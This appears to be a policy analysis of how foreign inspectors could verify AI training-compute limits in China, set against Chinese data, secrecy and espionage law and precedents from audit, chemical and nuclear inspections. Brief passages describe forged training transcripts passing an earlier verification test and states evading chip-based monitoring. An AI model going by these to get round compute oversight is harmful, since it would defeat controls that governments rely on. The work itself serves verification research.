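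In the example, checking about 150 chips a year gives a 90 per cent chance of detection. But a government could spread the run over many companies, so inspectors would have to treat the whole country as one owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million frontier AI chips for China. If they all performed like the chips in the example, inspectors would need to check about 1,700 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000, so two would be enough. However, the calculation assumes that the chips run logging firmware, which is still only a proposal, and that inspectors have a complete list of chips.

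Inspectors would struggle to get a complete list of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the limit on computation is lowered, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of an inspection system. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent efficiency, about 7,900 of these chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year, so a site could break a limit set at that level and still be too small for satellites to find reliably. Inspectors would also need sales and production records, which are in China for chips made there.

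Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse legal or sovereignty problems, but the chip count would raise several. The number of chips in one commercial data centre is probably ordinary business information. A national list of owners and locations could be important data or even a state secret, because the State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, requires agencies to protect data that becomes secret when combined. Serial numbers could also reveal that a company had obtained American chips in breach of US export controls, so a Chinese developer would want a guarantee that inspectors would not pass them to the US government.

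Inspectors would have to enter the data centre to compare the list with the machines. If the data centre counts as critical information infrastructure, State Council rules from 2021 forbid anyone to probe it for vulnerabilities, or do anything similar that might endanger it, without permission. Reading serial numbers would hardly count, but attaching equipment to the network might. The operator can give permission, so this is one of the easier legal obstacles to overcome.

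### Records of what the chips computed

A chip count sets an upper limit on the computation a developer could have done. To find out what the chips did, inspectors would need logs or independent measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner declared. The measurements come from an Nvidia H200, and some include training hidden in a period when the chip was supposedly answering users' questions.

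*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that the developer could not later present different files as the ones it had used. Inspectors would still have to work out from the fingerprints whether the run had kept to the limit.

Current readings and fingerprints contain no readable text and would probably count as general data. Raw logs are riskier because they may include users' requests, and therefore personal information, if the same chips also serve a chatbot. Sharing government clients' data would require those clients' consent.

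The measuring equipment could cause more legal trouble than the measurements. Operators of critical infrastructure must submit network products that may affect national security to a cybersecurity review, and a device that a foreign government helped design would almost certainly attract one. Baker and colleagues describe taps that intercept data passing between AI chips. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the October draft would restrict the technology for high-speed links between chips or nodes in large clusters, so engineers who had to understand those links to install a tap might receive controlled technology. A device at the outer connection avoids most of this risk. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, notes that the draft lists chip and cluster technologies as restricted rather than prohibited, so officials could license the disclosure.

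### Checkpoints, training data and recomputation

Inspectors can use recomputation to check that the training records match the finished model. They take one checkpoint, train it on the recorded data for a set number of steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript. The two will not match exactly, because small hardware errors build up, so the inspectors accept any difference below an agreed tolerance. They repeat only a few short stretches, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

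This method is not yet secure against a determined cheat. Shavit reports that researchers had forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of the test, and leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged code and data as an unsolved problem. Simpler precautions help. If every run must begin from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, a developer can't disguise one long run as several short ones, each below the limit. If the developer must fingerprint its data and settings before training starts, it can't invent a transcript afterwards.

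Checkpoints and training code are technology, so the export catalogue governs their transfer. Calling the transfer an inspection might not exempt it. Han Kun observed in April 2026 that Chinese regulators increasingly look beyond the form of a transaction involving core AI technology and consider more than whether ownership has changed.

Training data falls under the data laws, and how much of it inspectors need depends on the rule they are checking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a limit on AI-generated text, which inspectors might check by running detection software on the logged data. To check a cap on computation, they need the data only so that a computer can repeat the selected steps, and no inspector has to read it.

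### Secrecy and espionage law

The State Secrets Law covers economic development, science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. State bodies decide what to classify, and a private developer would normally hold secrets only if it worked for the state. A model trained partly on military documents would be an obvious case. The 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", meaning unclassified official information whose release would have harmful effects. A regulator's letters to a developer about a training run could qualify. The law lets state bodies give secrets to foreigners under separate state rules, so inspectors could possibly get approval to see even classified material.

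The Counter-Espionage Law puts inspectors themselves at risk. A 2023 revision extended its definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials that bear on national security and interests. The law does not define which data qualify. Espionage under this definition requires stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing the material, so an inspector who stays within an official authorisation should be safe. An inspector who photographs a neighbouring building's power supply, or asks an engineer about a customer outside the agreed list, has much less protection.

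State security officers can stop a suspect from leaving China, and the authorities can expel a foreigner and ban them from returning for ten years. Under the Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally brings five to ten years in prison. The maximum is life imprisonment or, in extreme cases, death. Chinese officials say that the espionage law targets a small number of illegal acts and that law-abiding companies have nothing to fear.

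Foreign companies remain worried because of recent cases. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients. They detained five Chinese employees and released them two years later. In 2025 a Beijing court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas to three and a half years for espionage, and the authorities published few details. The employees in both cases collected information for a foreign organisation as part of their work, as an inspector would, although neither case involved an official inspection.

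Chinese employees would face more danger than foreign inspectors, who can usually count on diplomatic help and expect to go home. This danger undermines the verification methods that need the least new technology. Baker and colleagues list staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and expect them to offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. In China, an engineer who privately told a foreign inspectorate about an undeclared training run could be committing a serious crime. Interviews would be safer if Chinese officials authorised them and agreed the topics, but staff would then have good reason to say as little as possible.

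### Checking a run with records taken abroad

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, and a developer in Hangzhou declares a run below the limit. Its model has 250 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives a total of 6 × (250 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12), or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer reports that the run took 109 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, these chips could have performed 1.9 × 10^26 operations in that time, nearly twice the limit. The declaration is therefore true only if the chips ran at about 40 per cent of full speed. Above 53 per cent, the run would have exceeded the limit. Real runs vary enough in efficiency that inspectors cannot tell from the number of chips and the length of the run whether it stayed within the limit.

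The developer saved 2,000 checkpoints, one after every 25 billion tokens. The inspectors want to repeat ten of the stretches between checkpoints, or half a per cent of the run, on their own computers abroad. On 1,000 similar chips, this would take about 11 days. They would measure how many operations each stretch takes and look for unusually large changes between checkpoints, which might hide extra training.

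For each stretch of training, inspectors need the training code, the data and the checkpoints from the start and end. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes up about 3.5 terabytes, so the 20 checkpoints would total about 70 terabytes.

The October draft's threshold for computation is also 10^26 FLOP, and the model is far below 2 trillion parameters. Unless the model ranks among the world's top ten, these checkpoints would therefore need a licence under that entry only if the declaration is false. MOFCOM could then refuse to release the evidence of a violation by applying its own catalogue, so a treaty would have to secure the licence in advance.

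The data would cause more difficulty. Ten stretches contain 250 billion tokens, or about 250 million web pages of 1,000 tokens each. If one page in 200 names a person in China who appears on no other page, the transfer would include the names of 1.25 million people, enough to require a security assessment by the CAC. Any core data would almost certainly have to stay in China. If the inspectorate had legal powers, the developer might also need separate approval under the blocking provisions.

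### Checking the same run inside China

The alternative is to bring the inspectors' computers to the data. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to any outside network. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, develop the idea into a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. For the run in Hangzhou, it could work like this:

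1. During training, the developer fingerprints its code, data and checkpoints and gives the fingerprints to the inspectors.
2. China and the inspectorate build a sealed cluster of about 1,000 chips in China, and experts from both sides examine its hardware and software.
3. The developer brings in the original files, and the cluster checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The inspectors choose ten stretches. Because the developer has already handed over the fingerprints, it can't alter the files to suit the choice.
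5. The cluster repeats the stretches and calculates the total for the run.
6. Both sides check the outgoing message, which says only whether the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and then erase the files.

Even if data stays on a Chinese server, the CAC counts it as exported if people abroad can search or download it. The inspectors must therefore have no remote access, and to be safe they should not be able to open the files on a screen in the building either.

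The answer contains no personal information and no technology. A strict official might still require approval for it under the Data Security Law, but one word is much easier to approve than 70 terabytes. The treaty would have to set the question in advance, because ten yes-or-no questions with different thresholds could narrow the total to one of 1,024 ranges. That might reveal a good deal to a competitor about how the developer trains its models.

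| Evidence | Main legal obstacle if it goes abroad | What remains if it stays in the joint facility |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and running time | Data Security Law; State Secrets Law for a national list | Inspectors must still visit the developer's data centre |
| Logs | Data Security Law; Personal Information Protection Law if they contain users' requests | Little, if inspectors cannot view them |
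| Checkpoints and code | Export catalogue | Inspectors might learn restricted technology while examining equipment |
| Training data | Security assessment; an effective ban for core data | Approval to use any state secrets in the facility |
| Final result | None, because the inspectors produce it abroad | Possible approval of the yes-or-no answer |

The joint facility would remove most of the conflict with the data and export laws but less of the conflict with secrecy law. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the developer's data centre held 20,000 chips and not 30,000. They would also need to look for undeclared chips elsewhere, which sealed computation cannot do. A visit could be impossible if the data centre shared a site with military equipment, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from such equipment.

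Foreign governments would have their own doubts about a facility in China, because China could tamper with the machines between visits or close the building during a dispute. Harack and colleagues assume continuous monitoring of all the hardware after a joint inspection, so some foreign staff or equipment would have to stay permanently.

### Fingerprints, sealed computation and zero-knowledge proofs

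Fingerprints can be used now and cause the least legal difficulty. Sending a checkpoint's fingerprint abroad does not export the model. Fingerprints of short, predictable items such as phone numbers are riskier, because anyone could find the original number by trying every possible one. The developer should therefore fingerprint large files, adding a secret random string to each one first. A fingerprint cannot show how much computation produced a file.

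Sealed computation is less ready. Many recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which each side inspected the code before it ran on private data from several organisations. Harack believes this could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a serious attack by the United States or China. A Chinese secrecy official would presumably agree. Existing technology could therefore make it easier to inspect an ordinary commercial model, but a model trained on classified material would need the stronger joint facility, which nobody has built.

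A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would disclose the least to inspectors. A developer could in principle prove that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations without showing anyone its data or weights or moving them off its own machines. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Shavit judged in 2023 that such methods could not yet handle the largest training runs. In 2024 a system called Kaizen still needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, and the model in the Hangzhou example is 25,000 times larger. Even a fast proof would cover only the run that the developer chose to prove, so inspectors would still have to count chips.

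*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing, which adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception, is not yet feasible. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. External monitoring devices might take only months to design and install, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round chip-based monitoring until researchers solve the remaining problems.

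### What a treaty would have to change

Beijing could approve a single inspection under existing law if the files stayed in China and contained no secrets. The developer would have to consent, the data centre's operator would have to authorise the visit, and MOFCOM would have to license any restricted technology that the inspectors might see. But the state could withhold any of these permissions after learning what the inspectors wanted to check. A system that needs new permission for each inspection therefore cannot detect a violation that the government wants to hide.

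A treaty could replace these separate decisions with a standing duty to give inspectors access. It would have to name the inspectorate as an approved recipient of data and set a deadline for export licences. The existing treaty exception for personal information does not cover important data, so China would need a new rule. The treaty would also have to say who decides whether something is a state secret. If the Chinese government could classify a data centre after inspectors asked to see it, it could avoid the duty. A compromise could let China withhold the contents of classified files but require it to disclose their digital fingerprints and the number of chips that processed them.

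Inspectors would need legal immunity for their official work, which arms-control treaties commonly provide. Chinese staff would need separate protection, because the inspectors' immunity would not cover an engineer who answered their questions. The simplest solution would be a Chinese law stating that giving agreed information to the inspectorate is not illegal disclosure under the secrecy, espionage or data laws. Without such a law, employees could not be sure that the treaty protected them, because China's constitution does not specify whether treaties override ordinary laws.

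Any treaty that conflicts with Chinese legislation requires ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which can also amend most of the laws involved. The committee could therefore approve the treaty and the protection for staff together. Developers can begin preserving evidence before either is approved. Shavit suggested that companies fingerprint the transcripts of their large training runs and publish the fingerprints. A Chinese developer could do this now with little legal risk, and if a treaty came into force years later, inspectors could check the old files against the fingerprints.

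## How have foreign inspectors gained access in China before?

American audit regulators spent 15 years trying to examine the files of Chinese accounting firms before China gave them full access in 2022. The dispute is the closest precedent for an AI inspection, because a foreign agency wanted to choose which files to examine and Chinese secrecy law restricted its access. Inspectors of chemical plants and nuclear facilities have had access for longer, under treaties that give them much narrower tasks.

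### Why China kept the audit inspectors out

Any company that sells shares to the American public needs an auditor that accepts inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. PCAOB inspectors check the auditor rather than the company. They interview the auditor's staff and read its working papers, which record the evidence behind its opinion.

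In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which oversees the country's stock markets, and other agencies issued a rule that barred audit working papers containing state secrets from leaving China and barred foreign regulators from inspecting Chinese audit firms without the CSRC's approval (Clifford Chance, 2022). Under the rule, Chinese regulators should lead any on-site inspection, or foreign regulators should rely on the Chinese regulators' results. When the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) asked in 2010 to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the "Big Four" accounting firms, the Chinese authorities refused.

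China later put a similar barrier into statute. Article 177 of the revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. It also bars anyone from sending documents about securities business out of China without the consent of the CSRC and other relevant departments. But the article lets the CSRC arrange cooperation with foreign regulators, so China could admit the inspectors without changing the law.

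The US and Chinese governments disagreed about how sensitive audit working papers were. These papers generally contain ledgers, lists of transactions, ownership charts and notes on a company's financial controls. In a May 2022 speech, *Resolving the Lack of Audit Transparency in China and Hong Kong*, YJ Fischer, then director of international affairs at the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued that none of this should include national-security information and that no other country had raised the problem. However, the papers can also include contracts with customers and suppliers, which could be sensitive for a state-owned oil company or a defence supplier.

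### The failed arrangement of 2013

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed a memorandum on enforcement in May 2013. It let each side ask the other for audit documents needed in an investigation, but did not provide for regular inspections. The CSRC could refuse a request if it decided the documents contained "sensitive information", according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered Into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators*. The PCAOB later added a note to its announcement of the memorandum, reporting that Chinese cooperation had been too limited to give it timely access to documents and testimony (PCAOB, 2013).

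The PCAOB also could not finish a 2016 trial inspection of one Chinese firm because Chinese authorities withheld or blacked out information the inspectors needed, Fischer said.

Chinese officials insisted on reviewing audit papers before the PCAOB saw them, and would give access only under a cooperation agreement. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB's reply that it had met similar legal requirements elsewhere through agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, so the demand for an agreement was ordinary. The difficulty was that China kept the right to decide, file by file, what the inspectors could see.

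### The threat of delisting

The United States first put pressure on the accounting firms. In 2012, the SEC charged their Chinese affiliates with failing to produce documents, and the affiliates later settled. The case gave the firms a reason to want an agreement, but they had no power to make one.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 made Chinese companies themselves bear the consequences of blocked inspections. If a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares. In December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) made its first finding that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing full inspections. It counted 15 audit firms that had signed reports for 191 companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

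By May 2022 the SEC had identified 40 companies at risk, and both houses of Congress had passed versions of a bill to shorten the period to two years. That change would expose almost 200 companies, including Alibaba, JD.com and Baidu, to a ban as early as 2023. Congress enacted it that December.

Fischer suggested that Beijing could withdraw companies it considered "too sensitive to comply" from American exchanges and open the files of the rest. In August 2022, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The agreement followed shortly afterwards, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022).

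### The agreement of August 2022

The two sides signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three rights:

- to choose the audit firms, audits and suspected violations without consulting Chinese authorities;
- to see complete working papers and keep information as needed;
- to interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

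The PCAOB can also pass what it learns to the SEC, including for enforcement. Under the agreement's special procedure for some "restricted data", inspectors may view the data only in private but may keep what they need to support their findings, according to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*.

The CSRC described the same agreement differently to Chinese journalists. It stressed that the terms bound both sides equally, that the two sides would discuss inspection plans in advance, and that the Americans would get documents through the CSRC, which would take part in their interviews with auditors. It also said that working papers do not generally contain state secrets, which was close to what Fischer had argued.

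The two accounts are compatible if the PCAOB alone chooses what to inspect and the CSRC then makes the arrangements. This division let Beijing say that no foreign agency was investigating directly on Chinese soil, as Article 177 requires, while Washington could say that China had no influence over what was inspected. An AI agreement would need a similar division, because Article 36 of the Data Security Law also puts a Chinese authority between the company and the foreign authority.

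### The inspections in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. Working there avoided an American inspection on mainland soil, and China's Covid quarantine rules may also have been a reason.

The inspectors chose eight audits to review, all of types to which China had previously denied access, including audits of large state-owned companies. They began with five, then added two after learning more about work the firms had done for other auditors, and one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. An AI inspector would want the same freedom to follow up on discoveries, but the CAC's approvals and MOFCOM's licences do not give it.

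To test the right to keep documents, the PCAOB asked for one batch halfway through the work and another at the end. The Chinese authorities met both deadlines, provided everything the inspectors requested and produced every witness, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding against China. This restarted the three-year clock, according to a statement by the SEC's chair on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

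The PCAOB was judging its own success, and it credited the 2020 law for the access. But its May 2023 inspection reports found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits it reviewed, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The PCAOB said such results were normal for a first inspection in any country. In November 2023, it fined PricewaterhouseCoopers' mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million over cheating in staff training tests.

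Eight audits are a small sample from some 190 companies. They show that China gave the American inspectors access to the files they asked for, including sensitive ones, but they do not show that the files contained everything the auditors had known.

### The new confidentiality rules of 2023

The CSRC and three other agencies replaced the 2009 rule in February 2023, effective 31 March. They dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections or that foreigners rely on Chinese results. Foreign regulators must now work through a cross-border cooperation arrangement, and Chinese companies and audit firms need consent from the CSRC or another competent authority before they cooperate.

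Audit working papers produced in China must still stay there unless the exporter obtains approval. A company also needs approval to give its auditor documents containing state secrets, and must report the transfer to the secrecy authorities. Companies therefore have to identify secrets when they give documents to the auditor, years before any inspector arrives. AI developers could similarly keep classified data out of any model they expect foreigners to inspect.

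The CSRC published a draft of these rules in April 2022, before the agreement, but issued the final version only after the first inspections had succeeded. An AI agreement might likewise begin with a trial under existing law, before China rewrites its general rules.

### Does the access still hold?

The PCAOB has continued its inspections every year since. In September 2025, board member George Botic said in the PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors* that the fourth year of inspections was under way and that every Chinese and Hong Kong firm inspected so far had fallen short of the board's standards.

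Botic also noted that about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, most of them with auditors from outside China. The agreement covers audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, so it does not apply to those auditors. The PCAOB planned to examine them closely.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit by a head of the board and that the Americans still regard continued full access as the condition for cooperation. The Chinese account carried by Yicai mentions only talks on continued cooperation and more exchanges.

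Inspectors therefore still had access four years after the agreement, and they now work on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) adds that Washington was then increasing its scrutiny of the agreement. If China obstructed the inspections again, the trading ban could now follow after two years.

### Chemical plants

China has admitted inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to its chemical industry since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Chinese officials say there have been several hundred inspections.

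The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how much they are used for civilian purposes. State Council regulations from 1995 require Chinese companies that make, trade or use listed chemicals to report their activities and accept official checks. A national office, now in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, collects the reports for the OPCW and receives the inspectors.

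The visits have narrow limits. For plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some civilian uses, the inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 plants and other chemical factories, they give five days' notice and stay for a day. No country has to accept more than 20 visits a year to plants in these last two groups. The inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. They can usually analyse samples on site.

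Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site, declared or not. The host may then cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. No country is known to have requested such an inspection, so nobody has tested how China would apply these rules at a secret military site.

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts the same duties, which makes inspections easier to defend at home. The United States does not allow samples to leave its territory for analysis. China also benefits directly from the convention, which requires Japan to destroy, under OPCW inspection, the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War.

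### Nuclear facilities

China has voluntarily opened some civilian nuclear facilities to inspection under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that came into force in 1989. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, but the other four recognised nuclear powers have also opened some civilian facilities voluntarily. An additional protocol from 2002 deals mainly with China's nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

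China gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. It has selected only a few, because it has little money to spend on countries that may lawfully own nuclear weapons. At those sites, inspectors compare the operator's records with the nuclear material present, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. Chinese rules from 1987 already required holders of nuclear material to have a licence and keep accounts, so the records existed before the inspectors came.

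China can remove a facility from the list, which has never included its military sites. The arrangement cannot show, and was not meant to show, how much material China has for weapons.

At one of the selected facilities, an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province with Russian centrifuges, inspectors have to check how much uranium the plant enriches, and to what level, without learning how to build the centrifuges. Inspecting an AI data centre poses a similar problem.

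### What made access possible

| | Audit papers | Chemical plants | Nuclear facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | Threat to ban trading in Chinese shares | Limits on chemical trade with countries outside the convention | Little |
| Reciprocity | Equal terms on paper | Same duties for all members | Similar offers by the other four nuclear powers |
| Scope | Audits of companies listed in the US | Declared plants and listed chemicals | Civilian facilities that China offers |
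| Location | Hong Kong, later also the mainland | At the plant | At the facility |
| Secrets | Special procedure for restricted data | Covered equipment and limited analysis | Military sites left out |

Strong pressure was decisive only in the audit case, where China had the least to gain from the inspections. It worked because the penalty was automatic, fell on companies that Beijing valued, and would end once inspectors had access. An American threat to block Chinese AI services would put less pressure on a developer whose weights are already free to download.

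The main value of reciprocity to the CSRC was that it could tell a Chinese audience it had equal rights. It had little occasion to use those rights, because few American companies list in China. In AI, China would probably want to use such rights, since it has its own reasons to inspect American models.

In all three cases, China could also keep its most sensitive assets away from routine inspection. Five state-owned companies delisted from the New York Stock Exchange, secret military sites have faced no challenge inspection, and the nuclear agreement covers only what China offers. A safety institute could accept such a limit, because it can learn a good deal from the commercial models China is willing to show. But the limit would be unworkable for a treaty capping the size of training runs, because inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared data centres.

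### Why AI is harder

The PCAOB treated the right to keep documents as essential to full access. China could hardly grant that right for model weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Someone who copies an auditor's file on Alibaba learns about its finances but cannot run its business. Fischer noted that audit files may contain pictures of a system's menus but typically not the software itself, whereas inspectors of AI models would be asking for the software.

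Chemical and nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because they measure a substance and usually leave it where it is. Testing a model's weights inside China and sending only the results abroad would follow the same principle.

A foreign institute could also inspect the firm that tested a model, as the PCAOB inspects auditors. If a Chinese firm such as Concordia AI had already tested a model, the institute could read the firm's test records, question its staff and choose which results to check, without access to the model's weights. The PCAOB can inspect auditors because they must register with it before auditing a company listed in the United States, but no AI tester has a comparable duty to a foreign institute.

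The inspectors in all three cases also knew what they were looking for. The PCAOB checks audits against written standards. The OPCW may inspect a Schedule 3 plant if it makes more than 200 tonnes of a listed chemical a year, and the IAEA bases its inspection plans on fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, that might be enough for a bomb. No treaty yet specifies whether an AI inspector should look for a certain number of computing operations, a dangerous ability or a missing safeguard.

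Any numerical threshold for AI would also become outdated faster than one for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now, but better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. An AI treaty would need a way to revise its thresholds, and each revision could reopen the argument over what inspectors may see.

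## Is the obstacle the law or the politics?

China let the American audit inspectors in without first changing the statute that had seemed to keep them out. The laws on data and technology may likewise not be the main reason why foreign safety institutes have had so little access to Chinese models beyond what the public gets. There are three possible explanations:

- The laws forbid deeper access.
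- Officials could allow it under the existing laws, but China's leaders have not told them to.
- Developers and foreign governments do not seek it, because of trade secrets, rivalry and distrust.

All three could be partly true, but they call for different remedies. New legislation would not help if nobody intended to ask for access.

### What the law can explain

Institutes also lack some kinds of access that the law does not restrict, such as early hosted access to an unreleased model. This suggests that the law is not the main obstacle.

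The timing also counts against a purely legal explanation. Until 16 October 2026, the export catalogue probably did not cover text-only models, so a developer could have registered a contract and sent an institute a private copy, as long as the weights did not count as important data or personal information. Chinese developers had strong models and this fairly easy route for about 21 months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but none is publicly known to have used it.

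The law better explains some narrower gaps, such as the details of undisclosed software flaws or the stored records that the EU's AI Office might demand.

### Could officials say yes?

Chinese officials have approved difficult transfers before, including most of DiDi's court documents and, apparently, TikTok's algorithm. No public case shows what they would do with a request from a safety institute, but their handling of AI exports in 2026 suggests they have discretion.

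The limits that officials discussed with developers before July could also have covered overseas access to unreleased models, according to AsiaOne. That could have ended any prospect of early testing from abroad. The draft controls in October did not restrict hosted access. The main statutes had not changed between the two, so the difference came from the government's judgement, which could change again.

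The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 and launched a year later, is another sign that officials have discretion. China's Ministry of Commerce promises extra support for technology exports between members, without mentioning testing or explaining whether the support means a faster licence, an automatic one or just advice. A model's weights are equally dangerous in a member state and a non-member state, so easier terms for members must depend on political relationships. Beijing could readily use them to favour a friendly country's institute, though there is no public record of it doing so.

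An official could not decide a particular case from the statements of China's leaders. Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in his July speech, so an official could cite it to approve or refuse a request. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Xi told Donald Trump on 24 September that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI and not guard against each other. MOFCOM published its draft controls 22 days later. A provincial official who received an unusual request from a foreign institute would probably wait for specific instructions.

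### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

Washington and Beijing held several rounds of talks on AI in 2026, which gave their leaders opportunities to issue such instructions. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that their delegations in Beijing in May discussed a protocol on best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency".

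The two governments announced the results after Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The most visible difference is that the American text replaces "AI" with "super intelligence". Both texts establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither passage mentions testing, evaluation or access to models, nor does the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

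In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under such an exchange, CAISI and a Chinese partner could compare how they measure hacking ability without either seeing the other country's models. This would still be useful because an institute can trust a partner's results more if it knows the method. It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place.

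The incident channel could carry some information that Chinese companies may not send abroad themselves. If a Chinese model found a serious flaw in foreign software, the Chinese government could warn Washington directly, while the tester could tell only the software's provider. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The government that sends an alert chooses what to include, and the recipient gains no right to examine the model.

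The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The 2026 talks show that both leaders are willing to discuss AI risks, but not that either has asked the other to open his country's models to inspection.

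### Does anyone ask for deeper access?

There is no public record of a foreign institute asking a Chinese developer for a private copy of a model or for early access to one. The institutes may have had little interest, expected a refusal, or asked in private.

The US government has often treated Chinese AI as a competitor to measure and stay ahead of. In May Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for the same reason. CAISI can estimate how far Chinese models lag by testing public ones without their developers' help. That gives the government less reason to bargain for more access, even though earlier access would be better for safety.

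A Chinese developer has its own reasons to be wary of CAISI. CAISI's parent, the US Department of Commerce, also manages the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed foreign organisations with controlled goods or technology without a licence. In June 2026, Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre relayed a Reuters report that the department had put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. If one of these companies let CAISI test an unreleased model, it would be showing the model to the department that might later blacklist it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the obstacles to cooperation and also mentions the accusations of AI theft.

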